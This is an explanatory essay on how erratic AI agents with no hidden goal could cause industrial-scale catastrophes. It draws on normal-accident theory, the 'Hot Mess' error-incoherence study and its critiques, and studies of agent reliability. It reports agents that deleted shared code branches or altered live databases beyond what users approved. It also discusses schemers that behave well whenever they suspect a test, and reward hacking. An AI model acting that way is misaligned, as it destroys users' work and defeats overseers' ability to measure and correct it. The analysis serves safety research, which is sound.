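# How capable but erratic AI agents with no hidden goal could cause a catastrophe

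## What an erratic agent is and how its errors could become a catastrophe

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps with little or no human input. Most discussion of how agents could cause a catastrophe is about agents that pursue a goal their makers did not intend. A smaller body of work is about capable agents that have no such goal but do harm because they behave inconsistently.

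Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant overnight. The operators have told it never to open a certain valve while the neighboring tank is above 80 degrees. After it has made more than four thousand sensible adjustments and the record of the job has grown long, the instruction stops affecting its choices, and it opens the valve with the tank at 95 degrees. Opening the valve does nothing for the agent's task, which was to keep the plant producing. If the operators ran the same job again from the start, the valve would probably stay shut.

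This agent is erratic, meaning that it is capable but its harmful acts serve no steady aim and vary over time or between runs. A run is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. The fading of the instruction is an example of drift, in which an agent's behavior gradually departs from its instructions or from its own earlier behavior.

### Scheming, bad goals and erratic action

Two other kinds of failure could also lead an agent to open the same valve. One is scheming, in which the agent deceives its overseers to advance a hidden goal, meaning a stable aim that it was not given and does not disclose. The other is openly pursuing a badly specified goal that its training rewarded. This second kind includes reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

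If each kind of agent did the plant job a hundred times, the one whose training rewarded only tons per hour would run the tank too hot in ninety or more runs, and the overheating would be obvious in the temperature log. The scheming agent might behave perfectly in ninety-seven runs and open the valve in the three when nobody was monitoring. The erratic agent might also finish ninety-seven runs without trouble, but open the valve in one of the others, dose a batch twice in another, and in the last shut down a pump that its own next step depends on.

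The failure rate alone cannot distinguish scheming from erratic action. Scheming differs in that the failures cluster where the model has an opportunity to scheme, and they serve the same end. Researchers can look for this pattern by resampling, which means restarting a model many times from a chosen point in a recorded run and counting how often it acts the same way. They can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. But resampling can miss rare acts. If an act has a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring in each run, a hundred runs will miss it about nine times in ten.

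*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) quantifies the contrast by splitting error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the error is the same in every run, and 1 means all of the error varies between runs. Most real agents will fall somewhere in between.

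Some failures do not fit neatly into this scheme. Recklessness is continuing with the assigned task despite signs that doing so may cause harm, and biased reasoning is interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the agent to continue. Either could appear in nearly every run, which makes it a steady fault, and neither requires a hidden goal. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of agent misbehavior. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes some of the entries, including an agent that deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction and one that tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic blamed overeagerness, meaning initiative beyond what the user would approve, and listed it alongside honest mistakes, hijacking by planted instructions, and goals of the model's own. When it published the list, Anthropic had not seen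 a model pursue its own goals in practice.

### Why capability makes erratic error more dangerous

A weak agent with these faults is mostly a nuisance, since it fails before it can do serious harm. A more capable one gets further into its task, and people give it more to do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) observed that AI systems have generally become more reliable and that companies have therefore deployed many more of them. If the error rate per action halves while the number of actions grows tenfold, the expected number of errors grows fivefold.

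People also give agents more permissions as they come to trust them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of the coding agent Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That interpretation is fair, but stepping in only helps if the user can catch the action in time or undo it, and an agent can issue a command and ten more that depend on it before a person has finished reading the first.

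People also check agents less on harder tasks. In the same data, people had some involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, partly because nobody can approve hundreds of steps one at a time. When people are still asked for approval, they may not review the requests carefully. Claude Code users accept 93% of the requests they see, and Anthropic describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. But the acceptance rate would also be high if most requests were fine. Bengio and colleagues cite better evidence, an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

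However, only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic examined appeared to be irreversible, which is reassuring about the typical action. But at that rate, a million actions would still include 8,000 that appeared irreversible. The data also come from early 2026, when about half of all agent activity on Anthropic's developer interface was software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to reverse.

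### Normal accidents and their critics

Engineers and sociologists were debating how small errors become disasters long before AI agents existed. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, based the best-known theory on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of the reactor core melted. His 2001 encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators followed their training, which made matters worse. The problem was recognized only after about two hours, by someone who had just arrived.

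Perrow's theory has two variables, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. Shared components, feedback loops and indirect instrument readings all add to it. Tight coupling means that one part's failure reaches other parts before anyone can step in, because the process cannot be paused, the steps have a fixed order, and there is little slack. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it breaks, the cause is easy to see. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning rare but inescapable, because small failures will eventually combine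 in a way that no safeguard was designed to handle. He wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign those systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

Perrow's theory of normal accidents suits erratic agents well, because it explains accidents that involve no malice and hardly any incompetence. An agent placed in a complex, tightly coupled system is one more part that sometimes fails, in ways that are hard to list beforehand. But the theory covers less than people often assume. Perrow denied that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger explosion or the Exxon Valdez oil spill were normal accidents. In all four, designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes. A gross error by one agent in a badly run plant may well be more likely to cause a disaster than a subtle interaction in a well-run one.

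The main alternative to Perrow's view came from Berkeley, where Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which did dangerous work with very few disasters. They called these high-reliability organizations and credited their record to leaders who valued safety as much as performance, constant training, close study of near misses, backup systems, and letting whoever knew most decide in a crisis. If they are right, good management can keep the risk low even in systems that Perrow would have closed.

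Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticized both Perrow and the Berkeley researchers in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argued that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it less tightly coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. This supports Perrow. The Berkeley researchers had described staff who "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". That condition does not hold for AI agents because, as Bengio and colleagues report, even developers often cannot explain a model's behavior or anticipate its specific failures, though careful management can still improve the organization around the agent.

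Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow was right that backup systems add complexity, but wrong to treat them as the only remedy. Engineers can also remove the hazard, separate the parts, or fit interlocks that physically block a dangerous action. They can protect against an accident without foreseeing all its causes, just as ships carry lifeboats although nobody has listed every cause of sinking. This seems the strongest of the three positions, and it also applies to agents. An interlock that keeps a valve shut above 80 degrees protects the plant even if an agent tries to open it.

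### What counts as a catastrophe

A usable threshold for a catastrophe is a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It comes from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, as reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which the state will enforce from January 2027, uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

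The law's figures are worth adopting, but its list of causes is too narrow for erratic agents. The list covers help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised conduct that is a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, and a model's evasion of control. An agent that wrecks a plant because it lost track of an instruction doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues for a wider view, in which people can lose control of things they depend on through AI disruption, without any AI gaining control.

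Ordinary accidents fall far below the threshold for a catastrophe. A deleted database that costs its owner $1 million does a thousandth of the damage required. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by Perrow's figures, exceeded the threshold at least 80 times over. Disasters on that scale are also harder to cause than the number of hazards would suggest. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years with the catastrophic potential of Bhopal. None became a disaster on that scale, because some necessary condition was missing, such as the right wind or a large population nearby. Timing also limited the deaths when the Flixborough chemical plant in England blew up in 1974, because it was a Saturday, when few workers were in and most of the townspeople were away shopping.

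### The pathway from error to catastrophe

For one agent's mistake to cross the threshold, five things have to go wrong:

1. Error: the agent chooses a harmful action, such as opening the valve.
2. Permission: its access lets it carry out that action with no effective check.
3. Speed or irreversibility: the action takes effect before anyone can stop it, or nobody can undo it.
4. Spread: the damage travels through tight coupling, or many copies or systems fail in the same way at the same time, which is called correlated failure.
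5. Failed recovery: backups, alarms, emergency crews or manual control do not contain the damage.

Breaking any one link prevents the catastrophe. If each of the four links after the error holds one time in ten, independently of the others, one error in 10,000 leads to catastrophe. Those numbers are invented. Multiplying four separately measured rates would probably give too low an estimate of the real figure, because one cause can make several links hold at once. A company under pressure to produce may drop the approval step, run the tank with no slack and cut the night crew in the same budget. An agent with access to the live system and its backups can damage both in one session.

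The error itself becomes likely with enough repetition. If each action has a chance p of being destructive, the chance that one action is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent actions are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one destructive act is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each action independently has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a serious error, the chance of at least one such error in 100,000 actions is about 63%. A thousand agents that each take a hundred actions a day would take that many in one day. Making each action ten times safer lowers the chance to about 9.5%, and keeping it under 1% requires an error rate of about one in ten million actions.

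The formula holds p constant, but drift would raise it as a job goes on. A destructive act also causes a catastrophe only if the rest of the chain follows. If the chance of that is the invented one in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe per action is one in a billion. The total risk is then negligible over 100,000 actions but reaches 63% again over a billion.

The timing of accidents matters as much as their number. Suppose 1,000 plants each have their own agent, and each plant has a 1% chance per year of an accident costing $2 million. If the accidents are independent, about ten plants will have one in a typical year, for a total loss of $20 million. A $1 billion loss would take 500 accidents in the same year, and the chance of that is below one in 10^700. Suppose instead that all the accidents come from a single cause, such as a faulty model update, which hits every plant at once in one year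 out of a hundred. Each plant's yearly risk is still 1% and the average yearly loss is still $20 million, but all 1,000 accidents now happen in the same year and cost $2 billion.

Errors that vary from run to run are close to independent, and independent errors do not add up to one disaster. For erratic agents to cause a catastrophe, either a single error has to occur in a system coupled tightly enough to spread it, or a shared cause has to make many agents err in the same way at once. Bengio and colleagues suggest that agents could fail together because they share base models or tools, and that errors could pass from one agent to another, but they found little evidence of either in deployed systems. The closest historical test is the year 2000, when a date fault threatened computers all over the world. Many systems failed, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world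 was less tightly coupled than many had thought, though he also credited the extensive testing and repair beforehand, which was possible because everyone knew the date in advance.

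## The "Hot Mess" experiment on whether AI failures scatter or repeat

How much erratic agents matter in the long run depends on how their errors change as they become more capable. Many writers on AI risk expected agents to become more consistent as they became more intelligent, and their best-known argument comes from decision theory. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with juice, pays for coffee, pays for tea, and then pays to get its juice back, three dollars poorer. A trader could repeat this "money pump" until the agent had no money left. An agent clever enough to notice this has a reason to make its preferences consistent, and an agent with fully consistent preferences acts as though it is pursuing one fixed goal.

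The argument shows that inconsistency puts an agent at a disadvantage when someone can exploit it, but not that training will remove inconsistency, or remove it sooner than other faults. The argument is also about agents whose preferences conflict, whereas the plant agent that opens the valve has lost track of an instruction.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher then at Google, argued in an essay on what he called the hot mess theory that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be. He noted that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on Earth and that they constantly sabotage their own plans. When language models misbehaved, he had almost never seen them pursue a clear rival goal. Instead, he saw poorly conceived actions that changed with small details of the prompt or with the random seed.

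To test the idea, he recruited 14 acquaintances with research backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them drew up lists totaling 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explains what an entity does. (One person took two of these roles.) None of them knew the hypothesis or ranked both qualities. The entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent, and this held among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike.

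This is thin evidence, and Sohl-Dickstein presented it as a pilot. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. They may also have called intelligent things incoherent because a crow's aims are harder for a person to make out than a sea anemone's. A commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a later critique on the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that the survey question conflated having one simple aim with not undermining oneself. For example, a thermostat has a simpler aim than Google, but that doesn't mean Google undermines itself.

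The essay's conclusion that people should worry less about misaligned AI ending humanity was even shakier. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one without being the more coherent one. Sohl-Dickstein had partly conceded this by describing an agent's effectiveness as roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. By that measure, an agent with ten times the capability and half the coherence would be five times as effective, and presumably able to do more damage.

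### Thirty answers to the same question

Sohl-Dickstein later joined Hägele and colleagues, who wanted to measure this rather than rely on opinions. They gave a model the same task about 30 times and checked whether it made the same mistakes each time. They ran the experiments in the summer of 2025 on reasoning models that were then at the frontier: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. All of them are now far behind the best systems.

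The experiment used four sets of tasks. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a search engine. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, from which the team took 5,700 questions. In SWE-Bench, an agent repairs real software and automatic tests check the repair; the team used 500 of its tasks. The last set asked models questions such as whether they would mind being disconnected. For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples were three answers to each of ten prompts, which placed different worked examples before the question. Some of the variation the team measured therefore comes from changes in the prompt rather than from chance.

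For each task they split the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

For a multiple-choice question, the target is a list with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so if A is correct, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). Each of the model's answers is also a list, with 1 for the option it chose, and the average of these lists gives the share of runs in which it chose each option. With squared error, the squared bias is the squared distance from the average to the target, and the variance is the average squared distance of single answers from their own average. If p(A) is the share of runs in which the model chose the correct option, the total error is 2(1 − p(A)) and the variance is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of all the options.

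| Answers when A is correct | Total error | Variance | Error-incoherence, squared error | Error-incoherence, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A in half the runs; B, C and D in a sixth each | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | about 1 |
| A in 90% of runs; B in 10% | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.9 | about 1 |

The model in the bottom row makes exactly the same mistake whenever it errs, yet its score is close to that of pure scatter. In general, if a model makes one particular error in a share q of its runs and is right in the rest, its error-incoherence under squared error is 1 − q, so the rarer the error, the more random it appears.

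The measure gives 0.1 or less for the plant agent that openly pursues tonnage, 0.97 for the schemer that opens the valve in three runs out of a hundred, and 0.98 for the erratic agent with its three different failures. It therefore classes an occasional schemer as a hot mess, and a researcher could not use the 0.01 difference to tell scheming from erratic action, even with far more than 30 samples.

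The last column of the table matters because Hägele and colleagues used squared error for SWE-Bench but mainly log loss for the multiple-choice tasks. Log loss penalizes a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. It requires a geometric average of the answers, in which any option that a run rules out loses nearly all its weight. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows that when every run gives a single letter, this average gives almost all its weight to the most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias disappears and the score is about 1, whether the model is wrong in 1 of 30 runs or in 14.

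If the most common answer is wrong, the score is roughly (1 − m)/(1 − c), where m is the share of runs that give the most common answer and c is the share that give the correct one. For example, suppose the correct answer is A. A model that answers B in 60% of runs, A in 30%, and C in the rest scores 0.57. If the model improved until A was its most common answer, its score would jump to about 1, even though it had become more accurate.

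Hägele and colleagues reduced the problem for the commercial models by asking them to give every option a probability, which makes the averages less extreme. They also repeated the analysis with squared error and found the same trends. The open models answered with letters, so the distortion mostly affects the comparisons between larger and smaller models.

### Longer reasoning went with more scatter

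The firmest finding is that the share of error due to variance rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions, on every kind of task and for every frontier model. Hägele and colleagues published this as curves with few numbers in the text, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Bias and variance both grew on questions that took longer, but variance grew faster. In an extreme example, in almost every sample, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers to a question about being disconnected.

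One commenter on LessWrong called this result trivial, since models make more mistakes on harder tasks and nobody would expect them to become more misaligned there. But bias on these tests includes any mistake that a model repeats, such as a wrong formula it always applies. Hard questions produce plenty of those too, so variance could have grown more slowly than bias, but it didn't.

The trend might come from the difficulty of the questions rather than the reasoning, because models may reason longer about harder questions. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) shows that this link can be strong. When left to stop by itself, an open model with 32 billion parameters wrote more than 8,000 tokens, or word fragments, on 312 of 560 mathematics problems. Those problems tended to be the harder ones, and the more the model wrote this way, the less accurate it was.

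Hägele and colleagues dealt with this by comparing answers to the same question. They split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They found the same pattern when they split the SWE-Bench runs by number of actions.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers an explanation that this comparison does not rule out. A short argument may justify only one or two of the options in a question, while a long one can make a plausible case for all four. Longer answers would then scatter more because of how the question is built, regardless of which model was answering.

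The paper's results give this critique some support. When the reasoning budget, a setting that allows or encourages a model to think for longer, was raised, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself caused the scatter, raising the budget should have increased it. Unusually long reasoning is more likely a sign that the model is struggling. Someone monitoring an agent can still use that as a warning, but forcing the agent to think less would probably not make it steadier.

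Cutting runs short may also have contributed. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) found that, in the curves it examined where accuracy falls as reasoning grows, most of the fall came from responses cut off at 4,096 tokens before the model had committed to an answer. Hägele and colleagues allowed far more tokens on GPQA, up to 32,000 for Sonnet 4 and 100,000 for OpenAI's models. On SWE-Bench, however, they stopped agents after 250 messages or an hour and scored the unfinished work as if the agent had changed nothing. If some long runs of a task finish and others hit the limit, the results will vary for a reason that has little to do with how the agent reasons.

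The team suggested that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it, but accumulation alone can't be the whole explanation. If each of n steps adds the same small error b plus independent noise with variance σ², the squared bias grows as n²b² and the variance only as nσ². Unless b is zero, the errors of long runs would then become more alike. Scatter is more likely to grow when an early slip changes the situation the agent faces next, so that runs that began the same way diverge.

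### Larger models and a toy optimizer

The results on model size are much weaker, and size predicted error-incoherence less well than reasoning length did. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoned about them. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less scattered on the easy groups and more scattered on the hardest. The pattern was similar on GPQA and with Google's Gemma 3 models, but Meta's Llama 3 did not follow it on MMLU.

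The abstract nonetheless emphasized that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls this selective, since coherence stayed level or improved with size in most of the experiments that tested it. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings, but those two were his 2023 survey and a toy problem with very small models. The results were mixed in the only setting with real language models, so the critic's argument is stronger.

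*An Investigation of Model Coherence* strengthens the criticism. The largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had higher error-incoherence than the smallest under the original measure, but the largest model in every family scored lower than the smallest under four alternative measures. Because the finding reverses when the measure changes, it is weak evidence for forecasts about far more capable systems.

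The toy problem is still interesting because it directly tests whether a model learns what to aim for before it learns to aim steadily. A simple program walks downhill to the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl, described by f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b), where b is the lowest point and A sets the shape. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 of these walks and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict each next step as a string of digits. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each network then made its own walks of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points, and the team measured where each walk ended.

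Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, and they reduced bias much faster than variance. The team concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. If the same were true of advanced AI, there would be less reason to worry about hidden goals but more reason to worry about accidents.

The critic objected that a small network misses the bottom because it is incapable, not because it has a different goal, so its falling bias is little evidence of what a capable system would want. David Johnston, who defended parts of the paper in the same discussion, answered that bias falling first is at least some evidence that models learn the right target early, though he left open how much. The experiment also measures variance only between starting points, because the networks always chose their most likely next digit and a second walk from the same start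 would have been identical. An engineer would call that a gap in coverage rather than unreliability, which the other experiments measure by comparing attempts at the same task.

Averaging several attempts reduced scatter, as theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. With E answers in a group, the variance fell by a factor of about E while the bias stayed the same. For a model with a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.6, averaging ten answers would lower error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.23. But they noted that averaging is impractical for actions that change the world. Once an agent has opened a valve, for example, it can't go back and make more attempts to average.

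### What newer models do

Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on the frontier models of late 2026. Several studies from that year ran newer agents more than once for other purposes, and their results are mixed.

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports three runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 data tasks. The model passed 65 tasks every time, failed 28 every time and had mixed results on seven. By the squared-error formula that Hägele and colleagues used for software tests, that is an error-incoherence of about 0.05. DeepSeek-3.2 and the older GPT-4o each had mixed results on 21 or 22 tasks. Three runs will miss some rare failures, but there would have to be a great many of them for variation between runs to account for most of Sonnet 4.5's error.

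The result was nearly the reverse for GLM-5.1, which *AgentLens* (2026) tested five times on each of 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its error-incoherence is therefore somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on how often it failed each of the 16. The researchers deliberately picked a mid-range model that would be unreliable on their tasks. A benchmark near the limit of a model's ability will produce many mixed results, and one with impossible tasks will produce consistent failures, so the choice of tasks may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

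In 8,000 runs with models that included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found accuracy of 82–87% on tasks where an agent took at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% where it took four or more. But on hard tasks, the grader marked the answer wrong in 52 of the 61 cases where an agent acted consistently. The researchers judged that in about 70% of these, the agent really had settled confidently on a wrong answer. Those agents failed steadily on the kind of task where the hot mess theory predicts scattered failures.

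A failure can also look random only because nobody has found what triggers it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested every possible input to math problems whose numbers could be changed, and the failures clustered on a small set of values. Such a model seems to fail at random to a user who sees a different number each time, but it would fail again whenever the same number came up. This kind of error could more easily cause a catastrophe than random errors, because one bad input could make every copy of a model fail at once.

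### What the word "incoherence" covers

Much of the anger about the paper came from its vocabulary. Hägele and colleagues originally called their measure "incoherence", which suggests confusion or self-defeating behavior to most readers. The critic pointed out that, by this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, while a superb model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely incoherent. Another commenter observed that good players of many games randomize on purpose, so their play varies because they are skilled.

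The team accepted much of this. One member replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and listed two other kinds of coherence they had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run resemble each other. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the accompanying blog post, which he said they had written much more hastily than the paper. The team renamed the measure error-incoherence in the paper and revised the post. Hägele and colleagues had written in the post that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence", and now write only that it doesn't imply more coherent errors. They also added a warning that their method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, which limits what it can show about hidden goals.

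The "Hot Mess" paper repeats the post's example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. Nothing in the experiments resembles this. The errors they counted were wrong answers on multiple-choice exams and failed software tests. A model that answers B on one attempt and C on the next is inconsistent, but it hasn't abandoned its task or undone its own work.

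The "Hot Mess" experiment did not measure coherence within a run, which may matter more for accidents. An agent could pick a different bad plan in each run and carry out every one competently. It would score close to 1, and any of those plans might wreck a plant. Johnston thought such an agent unlikely, because an agent that loses enough information to choose a new goal each time would probably also lose its goal halfway through a run and flail. That seems right for an agent that forgets things, but it is less convincing for one that misreads an ambiguous instruction at the start, writes its misreading into a plan and follows it.

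### How often, and in which direction

Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, also doesn't measure how much error there is. If one model fails in 20% of runs with an error-incoherence of 0.5, and another fails in 0.2% of runs with an error-incoherence of 0.9, the second is more of a hot mess by the paper's measure, but it produces less than a fiftieth as much scattered error. An operator who wants to know the chance of at least one destructive act in a million actions needs the failure rate, which can fall sharply even as error-incoherence rises.

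Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the two are separate, and the revised post says so throughout. He maintained that the superb but "incoherent" model would still be much better to have, because any unintended goal it pursued would not stay the same across copies or over time. This is a fair point about AI takeover, which would presumably require many actions toward one goal, but it is less reassuring about harm from a single action, such as a command that deletes the backups.

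He also rejected the charge that the paper assumes schemers away, arguing that a deceptive schemer fits the bias category because it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true of a schemer that acts on its goal in nearly every run of the task under test, but the one that opens the valve three times in a hundred scores 0.97 for incoherence. If a schemer behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its scheming adds no error, and researchers would be measuring only its honest mistakes. The critic made the same point, that a schemer could look both incoherent and friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it.

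Johnston's defense of the work is more modest and more persuasive. One influential theory of AI risk holds that a model's general competence will outrun its training in what to want. Such a model should fail consistently, because it would be good at pursuing the wrong goal. If models' errors scatter instead, that counts a little against the theory. He thinks the paper's results only very slightly support the idea that highly capable AI will fail through confusion more often than through scheming, and they can't support much more than that.

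The results support even fewer conclusions about badly specified goals. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a part that comes from missing the training objective and a part that comes from training toward the wrong one. They believed their own tasks had no meaningful bias of the second kind. Where it exists, they expect it to dominate, because greater capability reduces the other sources of error but not this one, so they recommend more work on reward hacking.

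### Training for long tasks

AI companies are also working hard to make agents keep to a plan. Several LessWrong commenters found it absurd to suggest that agents become less coherent as they become more capable, when the industry is competing to lengthen the tasks that agents can finish. The critic added that the paper's theoretical argument would also support false conclusions. Hägele and colleagues had written that systems that optimize a fixed objective form a set of measure zero among all possible dynamical systems, meaning that a system picked at random would almost never be one. The same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training routinely produces them.

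Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison and said it was his point, since every interesting property takes effort to train. He said companies work hard to reduce the total error rate but make no meaningful effort to change how the remaining error divides between bias and variance.

The distinction is sound, but an agent can reliably complete long tasks only if it rarely makes scattered errors. If any one slip ruins the job, an agent that finishes a 10,000-step job half the time must slip on no more than about seven steps in 100,000. Agents that can do such jobs are therefore much steadier per step than their predecessors, whatever share of their remaining error is scatter. The danger may persist because their owners then give them longer jobs, and because agents can often recover from the ordinary slips that training penalizes, while irreversible slips may hardly ever come up in training.

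### Three ways to open the wrong valve

*Error-incoherence* describes results but doesn't explain what caused them. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates three causes that would need different repairs. The plant agent might have read the rule about the valve and lost track of it over a long job. It might never have checked the tank's temperature, although it could have done so with one query. Or it might have known both the rule and the temperature and decided that production mattered more.

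The essay proposes a test for each cause. Researchers would take a recorded failure and repeat the relevant instruction just before the fatal step. If the agent now behaves well, it had lost the context. If not, they would give it an explicit way to request more information before acting and see whether it stops to ask. Failures that persist after both changes would point to wrong values, and possibly to a model that had been pretending to share its developers' aims. The essay predicts that lost context explains most of the measured scatter, since forgetting should get worse with length while the other two causes should stay roughly constant.

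That is a prediction, and the exam questions are weak evidence for it. GPQA gives a model nothing to look up and no safety rule to forget, so when its answers vary, the simplest explanation is that it doesn't know the answer and is guessing. The software tasks are more like the plant, because an agent can forget a requirement or fail to open a file that contains a relevant warning. But an agent doing these tasks can usually try again after a mistake, and a single careless command rarely does lasting harm.

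## Repeated tasks and long-running businesses

An agent that finishes longer jobs than its predecessor must make mistakes less often at each step, but it may still fail when it repeats a job it has finished before. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tried to measure this kind of reliability for 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers study how a system fails as well as how often, and divided reliability into four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics in total.

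| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and the squared gap between confidence and outcome |
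| Safety | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, and how serious the violations are |

Two of these metrics matter most for erratic agents. For outcome consistency, the team ran each of T tasks several times and recorded pₜ, the share of runs of task t that succeeded:

Outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, 0 if the agent passes half the time, and 0.36 if it passes four times out of five. This metric measures how much the runs disagree, while error-incoherence measures how much of the error comes from disagreement.

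For harm severity, a language model reads the record of each task and grades every broken rule as low, medium or high, worth 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Each task with a violation takes the value w of its worst one:

Harm severity score = 1 − (average w over tasks with a violation)

A higher score therefore means milder violations.

The preprint's formula for outcome consistency was wrong. It gave 0 to any task on which the runs disagreed at all, even if four out of five agreed, so the preprint's figures greatly understate how consistent the agents were. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the final version corrects it.

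### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at every task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They also reworded each task five ways and made tools fail a fifth of the time.

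Rabanser and colleagues concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some still failed when a user reworded a request.

The scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* support a milder version of this conclusion. The least accurate agent got 16.7% of tasks right and had an overall reliability of 0.69. The most accurate got 80% right and had a reliability of 0.85. Reliability had less room to improve, but the most accurate agent still closed a smaller share of the gap between the least accurate agent's score and a perfect one, about 52% compared with about 76% for accuracy. The overall reliability score also averages in robustness, which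 was already near its maximum for most models.

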